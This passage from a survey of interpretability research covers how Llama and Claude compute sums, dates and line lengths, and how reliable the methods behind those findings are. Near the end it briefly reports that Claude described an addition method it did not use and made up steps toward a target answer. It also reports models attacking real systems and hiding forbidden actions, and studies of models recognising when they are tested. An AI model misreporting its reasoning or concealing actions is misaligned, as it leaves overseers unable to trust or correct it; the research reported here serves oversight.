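where h comes from the run being edited and h′ from the saved run. If h = (3, 1), h′ = (1, 5) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the dot products are 2.6 and 4.6, so the edit adds 2r and gives (4.2, 2.6). The value along r now matches the saved run, and everything perpendicular to r stays as it was. With several perpendicular directions, there is one such term for each. Training adjusts the directions until Llama's answers match the program's as often as possible, while Llama's own weights stay fixed.

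Feucht and colleagues trained the directions on 3,584 pairs of questions that Llama answers correctly and tested them on 512 other pairs. They used at most 16 directions out of the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, at the last position of the prompt, and trained separately for each task. These are the accuracies around the MLP in layer 18:

| Quantity swapped | Months | Weekdays | Hours | Plain sums |
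|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (first number), before the MLP | 93.4% | 98.7% | 94.0% | 61.7% |
| Offset (second number), before the MLP | 97.5% | 98.5% | 95.6% | 63.8% |
| Answer, after the MLP | 85.2% | 98.3% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

The accuracy for swapping the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points immediately after the MLP in layer 18. Much of the combining of the two inputs therefore happens in this MLP. In plain sums, the two numbers are already harder to separate before it, perhaps because Llama has partly combined them.

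The month circle is missing at this point. Probes detect it at the starting month's name in every layer, but they cannot reliably detect a circle for the answer at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

### From sums to months and back

If Llama computes 14 before answering "February", copying the activations for "6 + 8 =" into a month question should make it answer "February", whatever the question asked. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying activations along the directions that represent the answer in the two tasks. In layer 18, this swap gave the predicted result at least 40% of the time for each of the three cyclic tasks. For months, it worked about as often as Llama answers ordinary month questions correctly.

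The reverse swap is more informative. Copying from "six months after August" into any plain sum should make Llama answer 14 (8 + 6). Over 60% of these swaps produced the predicted sum, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds in month questions because it never needs them there. None of the swaps made Llama output a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although the answer to both is March and the two sums would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

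The method also recovered sums from questions that Llama gets wrong. "Twenty months after October", for example, has the sum 30, which corresponds to June. For month questions with wrong answers, 63% of the swaps into plain sums still produced the correct sum. In many of these cases, Llama evidently adds correctly but fails to turn the sum into a month.

Llama thus uses the circle that Engels and colleagues found to identify the month named in the question, but it doesn't perform the addition on that circle. The circle need not have formed to support arithmetic, since Karkada and colleagues showed that word statistics alone can produce one.

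### The circles that the addition does use

Llama's addition uses its own circular representations, with periods that suit base 10. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and found that the same probes also revealed circles in questions about months, weekdays and hours.

They then used the probes to steer the model. For "four months after March", the sum is 7. To change it to 6, they moved the activations to 6/10 of a turn on the circle of period 10, 1/5 of a turn on the circle of period 5, and so on. They expected Llama to then answer June instead of July. On average over all questions, the steering shifted the probabilities to the intended answers in every task.

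But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. The results also varied between questions, with steering mostly failing for "three months after January" but working well for "seven months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the company where much of the team works, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. An effect at ten times the natural size shows that later layers can respond to these circles, but it is weaker evidence that the circles determine the answer in ordinary use.

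Yudin (2026) reproduced the probes and the steering in *Algorithms in a real LLM*. Steering with a factor of 5 produced the intended answer for 79% of month questions, compared with 66% for a factor of 10. When Yudin removed the probes' twelve directions from layer 18, accuracy fell only from 69% to 67% on weekdays and from 92% to 86% on plain sums, so the model must also carry the sum in other forms. Yet removing twelve directions found by newly trained probes from the same layer cut weekday accuracy to about 25%, which is hard to reconcile with the first result.

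### Twenty-eight neurons

The neurons in the layer-18 MLP provide better evidence that the mechanism matters at its natural strength. Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output lies along the directions that hold the answer to plain sums. Only 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, scored above a threshold chosen by eye. The table shows accuracy for offsets of up to one cycle when they set the activations of these neurons, or of all the others in the layer, to zero.

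| Task | Intact | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The paper also gives 97% for the intact model on hours. Removing all the other neurons in the layer did far less harm than removing these 28, so the damage is not just a general effect of deleting neurons. The researchers selected the 28 neurons using plain sums, but the neurons also mattered for dates and times, and for reworded questions, such as one about a birthday some months away. The model still does much better than guessing when these neurons are removed, so they are not the whole mechanism.

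Because Llama's MLPs are gated, a neuron can multiply one factor that depends on the starting hour by another that depends on the offset. About 17 of the 28 neurons separate the inputs this way in the cyclic tasks. In neuron 8887, one factor is active when the hour is a multiple of five, and the other when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Gating directly produces the kind of product that toy networks have to approximate with ReLU. In plain sums, however, both factors of every neuron respond to both numbers.

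The neurons form groups, each with its own period. A neuron's output is an arrow in the plane of its period, and its activation sets the arrow's length and can reverse it. The arrows in a group add up to one that points approximately to the sum on that circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the positions should be:

| Period | 18 | 4 | Their sum | Numbers at this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0, 2, 4, … |
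| 5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 7/5, the same as 2/5 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 8/10 | 4/10 | 12/10, the same as 2/10 | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |

All three circles are consistent with 22, but also with 2, 12 and 32. Longer periods have to separate these four numbers. On the circle of period 20, 18/20 and 4/20 add up to 22/20, which is the same position as 2/20, and this rules out 12 and 32. The circle of period 50 separates the remaining two, since 22 is at 22/50 and 2 is at 2/50.

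As in ordinary addition, the shorter periods help separate neighbouring numbers. Two of the 28 neurons have period 2 and distinguish odd from even sums. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two, some probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours.

Neurons that share a period combine into a position on a circle, which is evidence for an algorithm rather than a bag of heuristics. However, nobody has yet replaced the 28 neurons with a single formula that has few adjustable values.

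### Could the search have created the result?

Distributed alignment search looks for directions that fit the hypothesis, so it might succeed even if the hypothesis is false. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen if the search may use any reversible function of the activations instead of just directions. Their theorem assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that activations in each layer can produce every possible output. Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has some reversible function that matches the network to it perfectly.

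Activations that differ for every input identify the input. A flexible enough function can therefore act as a lookup table that finds the answer the algorithm would give after a swap and inserts activations that produce it. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the function performs.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also showed this in practice, using a task of completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With flexible functions, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear functions came close to 100% only on the trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. The flexible functions failed when the test sentences contained names not in the training sentences.

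Feucht and colleagues used only linear directions, so the theorem doesn't apply to their result. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer some support for restricting the analysis to linear directions in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), where they knew of no pretrained language model that stores a quantity of this kind non-linearly.

But linear directions can also mislead, as Sutter and several of the same colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (2026). Suppose one activation records whether a sentence is about a man (−1) or a woman (1), and nothing later in the model reads it. Another activation decides the verb, "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative. In two singular sentences, one about a man and one about a woman, this second activation is −0.5. A search may settle on a direction halfway between the two activations. Copying the value along that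 direction from the woman's sentence into the man's changes the man's activations from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes "are". The model then looks as if it chooses the verb by gender, even though it never uses the gender activation. The researchers found such false features in real language models, including in two-digit addition.

High accuracy within one task is therefore not enough. The 512 test pairs are also a weak check here. Llama answers only about 70 of the 98 weekday questions correctly, so nearly every question in the test pairs must also have appeared in training, in other pairs.

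The swaps between tasks are a much stricter test, because the researchers never trained the directions to turn 14 into February or to distinguish a sum of 3 from one of 15. The swaps that recovered the right sum from questions Llama answered wrong are especially convincing, because the researchers trained the directions only on questions it answers correctly. But Llama could store the sum in the same format in both tasks without ever using it, and a false feature could exploit that unused record.

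The neuron ablations are the best answer to that objection, because setting 28 activations to zero doesn't involve swapping anything along learned directions. The researchers did use the directions to choose the neurons, but if the directions had nothing to do with addition, these neurons would be unlikely to matter so much more than the rest of the layer. Together, the swaps and the ablations are strong evidence that Llama computes an ordinary sum before producing the month, though neither the directions nor the steering would be convincing alone.

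### Gaps in the account

The weekday results fit less well because weekdays have no standard numbering. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from weekday questions into plain sums, the answers were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and do not claim to understand how Llama numbers the days.

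All of these swaps and ablations were done on one model. Engels and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and the earlier Llama 3 8B, and either might still add by rotation. Yudin found hints of a partial version of the base-10 mechanism in Qwen 2.5 7B, where only the probes for periods 2 and 100 were strong. Feucht and colleagues also did not study questions that require counting backwards or finding how far apart two months are.

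The least understood step is the last one, from 14 to February. Llama does badly on questions like "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", so it probably doesn't apply a general rule for remainders. It might have learned separately which month belongs to each sum, which would fit the decline in accuracy as sums grow, but nobody has tested this. The step matters because many of the wrong answers seem to arise there, after Llama has found the right sum.

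## Arithmetic and counting inside Claude, and the limits of explaining frontier models

Outsiders can run experiments on Llama's activations but not on Claude's. Anthropic's researchers have published two studies that come close to reverse-engineering arithmetic in a commercial model. Both examine Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024 as its lightweight production model. One covers two-digit addition among many other tasks, and the other explains how the model tracks the length of a line of text.

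Researchers who study modular addition know that waves suit the task, so they look for waves. Anthropic's researchers instead broke Claude's activations down into features without specifying what the features should represent, then traced which ones led to the output.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes from one prompt to one output token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, build one as follows.

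1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Claude's MLPs. Theirs has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. They name each feature after the passages of text that activate it.
2. Run both networks on the prompt. Where the transcoder's activations differ from Claude's, add an error node that makes up the difference. Copy Claude's attention weights and hold them fixed.
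3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the logits. These contributions are the arrows of the graph.
4. Delete whatever contributes little, and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Change a group of features in Claude itself and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affects the answer, although the model also has a shortcut that skips it.

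The interventions are essential because the graph describes the transcoder rather than Claude. Nobody can interpret the graph's error nodes, and because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why Claude attends to one word rather than another. The interventions are themselves partly circular, because the method holds activations in earlier layers at the altered values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in Claude's output, which the method doesn't guarantee.

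### Two paths to 95

To find out what the arithmetic features respond to, Lindsey and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the active features form two parallel paths:

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read an input | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| Combine the inputs | near 36 plus near 60 | ending in 6 plus ending in 9 |
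| Describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. Claude doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1, because the rough path works with whole numbers rather than single digits.

Zhou and colleagues had found the same division between size and remainder in GPT-2-XL. But Lindsey and colleagues describe the middle step of the last-digit path as a lookup table, not a rotation. A full table for adding two digits has 55 entries if order doesn't matter, and 6 + 9 is one of them. The Clock algorithm would replace this table with positions on a circle of period 10.

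The graph is not enough to determine which description is better. A transcoder describes activations with features that are mostly inactive, so it could cut a smooth circle into pieces that look like separate entries. The same ambiguity made it hard to tell waves from rules of thumb in Llama's neurons.

Claude also uses the feature for 6 + 9 in text that contains no explicit sums. In a table of astronomical observations, one measurement starts at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so Claude predicts that it will end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps Claude predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 = 18 does.

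The output of an addition feature can also be an intermediate result. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push Claude towards answering 9, but other features detect that the expression continues, and Claude answers 27. This reuse is better evidence of a general procedure than high accuracy on sums. It resembles Llama's use of the same 28 neurons for sums, months and hours. Researchers have not explained how Claude determines that a citation calls for addition, or which numbers to add.

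When asked how it got 95, Claude said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same two paths as before, so Claude described a method it did not use. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while training shaped its actual method separately. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, mentions another kind of misleading explanation, in which Claude started from the number it was supposed to reach and made up steps that led there.

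These examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. An experienced reader can usually understand the overall picture in a successful graph within one to two hours, and the interventions take longer.

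### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned books often have lines with a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line ends, Claude needs the number of characters so far in the line, the width of the document's lines and the length of the next word. The input contains none of these quantities, because it consists of tokens of varying length. In the main example in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), lines have at most 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so Claude predicts a line break.

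Gurnee and colleagues averaged Claude's activations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisting curve, and six directions contain 95% of their variance. The curve avoids the very large range of activations that a straight line would need for 150 distinguishable positions, and it avoids taking up too much of the residual stream, as a separate direction for each count would.

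Gurnee and colleagues found the curve through ten features, each active along one stretch of it. One responds to roughly 35 to 55 characters, the next to 45 to 65, and the stretches get longer as the count rises. The set of active features and the position on the curve are therefore two ways to describe the same count. Removing the curve's directions substantially worsened Claude's predictions only where a line break came next. When they moved the activations to the position for another count, Claude's prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

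Several attention heads build the count together. One attends to the last line break for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output amounts to the number of tokens times their average length of about four characters, corrected for long and short words. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

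Other heads compare the count with the line width. If both lay on a circle, a head could rotate the count i by a few characters, ε, and compare the result with the width w. Its attention score would be

cos(ω(i + ε − w))

which peaks when the line is ε characters short of full. This has the same form as the Clock's score for a candidate answer. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the heads do turn it in this way. One head alone cannot tell 5 remaining characters from 17, so several heads with different offsets share the work.

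In later layers, the model represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given one position with a line break and one without, it ranked the position with the break higher 91% of the time.

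The explanation also led to a new prediction, that inserting the characters "@@" into ordinary text would disrupt the count, and it did. The prediction came from the fact that the counting heads sometimes attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to source code. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested left the line break as Claude's top prediction. The few that badly disrupted it were mostly code symbols, and they tended to distract the same heads.

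### Where the ripples come from

Gurnee and colleagues compared the activations for different counts and found a pattern they call ringing. Neighbouring counts have similar activations, more distant ones have opposed activations, and still more distant ones are slightly similar again. This pattern appears as ripples in the curve.

Fourier components explain how such a pattern can arise. Suppose the positions lie on a circle and each should be similar only to its closest neighbours. Written as a function of distance, this ideal similarity is a narrow peak, which is a sum of waves of many frequencies. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps only a constant and the two slowest frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine. For a very narrow peak, the similarity at an angle θ becomes approximately

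(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

| Distance round the circle | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The missing fast waves would have cancelled the dip at 108° and the rise at 180°.

Ripples alone do not show that Claude uses waves. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its nearest neighbours and repels the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve without any Fourier transform. Rotation is better evidence, because a matrix can move every point on a curve made of waves to the next by rotating each frequency's cosine and sine by the right angle. No matrix can do this on most rippled curves. The heads that compare the count with the width need to shift points in roughly this way.

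Pure waves fit the curve well but not exactly. Fourier components explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of the best possible directions. Part of the difference arises because the curve represents high counts less precisely than low ones, whereas pure waves would represent all counts with equal precision.

Claude's waves are also slower than those in toy networks. The transformer that adds modulo 113 has key frequencies scattered between 14 and 52, because representing 41 and 42 similarly doesn't help it. But lines of 41 and 42 characters nearly always require the same prediction, which favours slow waves.

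Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They found such curves for quantities that the model can get from the current token, but tasks that combine information from several positions produced more complicated or incoherent shapes. Claude's character count doesn't fit this pattern, since it combines information from many tokens and still forms a clean curve. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared several open models and found that the ability to break lines doesn't depend simply on model size.

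### Are toy tasks easier in kind?

Stephen Casper of MIT and other critics argue that toy tasks are an easier kind of problem than the tasks that matter, not just a smaller one. With modular addition, researchers know what a correct procedure must achieve and which mathematics describes it, so they can look for a match in the weights. With a language model, most of the work is finding a hypothesis worth testing, and success on a toy task is little evidence that anyone can do that.

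The line-length study supports the critics here. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and activation patching, with little progress. They were looking for straight-line representations, and had not realised that Claude represents the count and the line width separately, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. Yet the task was simple to define, and they could generate as many examples as they liked. Lindsey and colleagues also expect that finding hypotheses will often be the hardest part.

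Researchers can know the task and still explain the network incorrectly, as happened with the first two accounts of the permutation network. Similar errors in a language model could go unnoticed for much longer.

Defenders of toy models reply that the same motifs recur in larger networks. GPT-2-XL and Claude both separate a number's rough size from its last digit, and the heads that detect the end of a line rotate a representation much as the Clock does. After finding one such head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that others must exist. Defenders also argue that working through small models trains researchers' intuition, and they can point out that Nanda did not know the transformer's algorithm before reading it from the weights.

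These motifs are useful, but they all concern numbers and positions. Gurnee and colleagues needed the features to know where to look, and doubt that they could have reached the same clarity without them. For the part of the task that depends on meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum", they relied entirely on features and had no geometric account. The defenders' case is therefore strongest for arithmetic and counting, and much weaker for deception or hidden goals, because nobody has a formula for those to compare with.

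The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Casper, Nanda, Lindsey and Batson (a senior researcher on both Claude studies) all coauthored Sharkey et al.'s list of open problems, which warns against relying on toy networks.

When they don't already know the answer, researchers also need better protection against false explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. Wu and colleagues similarly repeated the tests of the coset explanation on networks that add modulo 53,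 where the explanation cannot apply, and found that the tests still succeeded.

### Neurons with one main job

Anthropic's researchers trained a transcoder because they considered individual neurons too hard to interpret. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. If individual neurons were interpretable, researchers could study the model directly and would have no error nodes to account for.

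In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neural networks are mostly clean. Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire looked separately at the positive and negative activations of each neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They estimate that about 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unclear. Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

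Many apparent mixtures make sense once their history is known. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who sees only the final neuron might think the combination is arbitrary.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Facts usually involve many neurons, but these generally represent related concepts.

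Readable neurons already have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

The number of neurons a model uses at once is a separate problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts of a Qwen model that process each token, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but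 their number grew about twentyfold, so an explanation of a single prediction has many more parts in the larger model.

Knowing what each neuron does also doesn't explain how the neurons work together, which was the missing step in the permutation network. A language model has many circuits, and the same neuron can be part of several. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the architectures of frontier models are not public, so it is also unclear how far the results apply to them.

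### Weights that only add noise

The connections between features can mislead even when the features themselves are perfectly readable. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* trains a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and multiplies its matrices to calculate the direct connection between every pair of components, such as from an input token to an output token. These connections, called virtual weights, all pass through a residual stream of 256 dimensions, while the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. The components therefore cannot all be perpendicular, and some unrelated ones end up strongly connected.

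The researchers use "interference" for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. For example, the largest direct connection from the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", favours "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training text. This does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it, but someone who read the weights in order of size would mistake it for the most important thing the model had learned about "IN".

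To separate useful virtual weights from interference, the researchers measured how much each weight changes the model's output and whether removing it raises the loss. A weight's size did not reliably predict either. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1.

Removing 85% of the roughly 331 million virtual weights still leaves some 50 million, about 17 times the number of weights in the original model. In the transformer that adds modulo 113, by contrast, ten patterns accounted for nearly all of the matrix from neurons to logits. Researchers could read the algorithm off its weights because the task needed so few connections. The language model may have a better set of components with fewer connections between them, but nobody has found one yet.

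### Two teams change course

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had already dropped ambitious reverse-engineering as its main goal. Its members include Nanda, Chughtai and Engels, who led the studies of the transformer that adds modulo 113, the permutation network and the circles of months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they and five colleagues, including Smith, announced that they would work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and measure their progress by experiment. They advise choosing a task that stands in for such a problem, trying simple methods such as prompting or probes first, and using more complicated methods only when those fail.

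In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness (whether a model recognises that it is in a test) in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Researchers can investigate this without a full account of the model's algorithms. Nanda changed his view of what is worth pursuing in large models without retracting the modular addition result, which he had already said people overrate.

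Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives priority to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their outputs may no longer be enough to notice bad behaviour. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to each incident.

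Full explanations are too slow for this. Gurnee and colleagues say their geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time, and it covered one narrow skill of a small production model. They did not explain how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines or how it handles words made of several tokens. Automated labelling could reduce the work, but someone still has to test whether the labels explain the computation. According to Lindsey, explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations in its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
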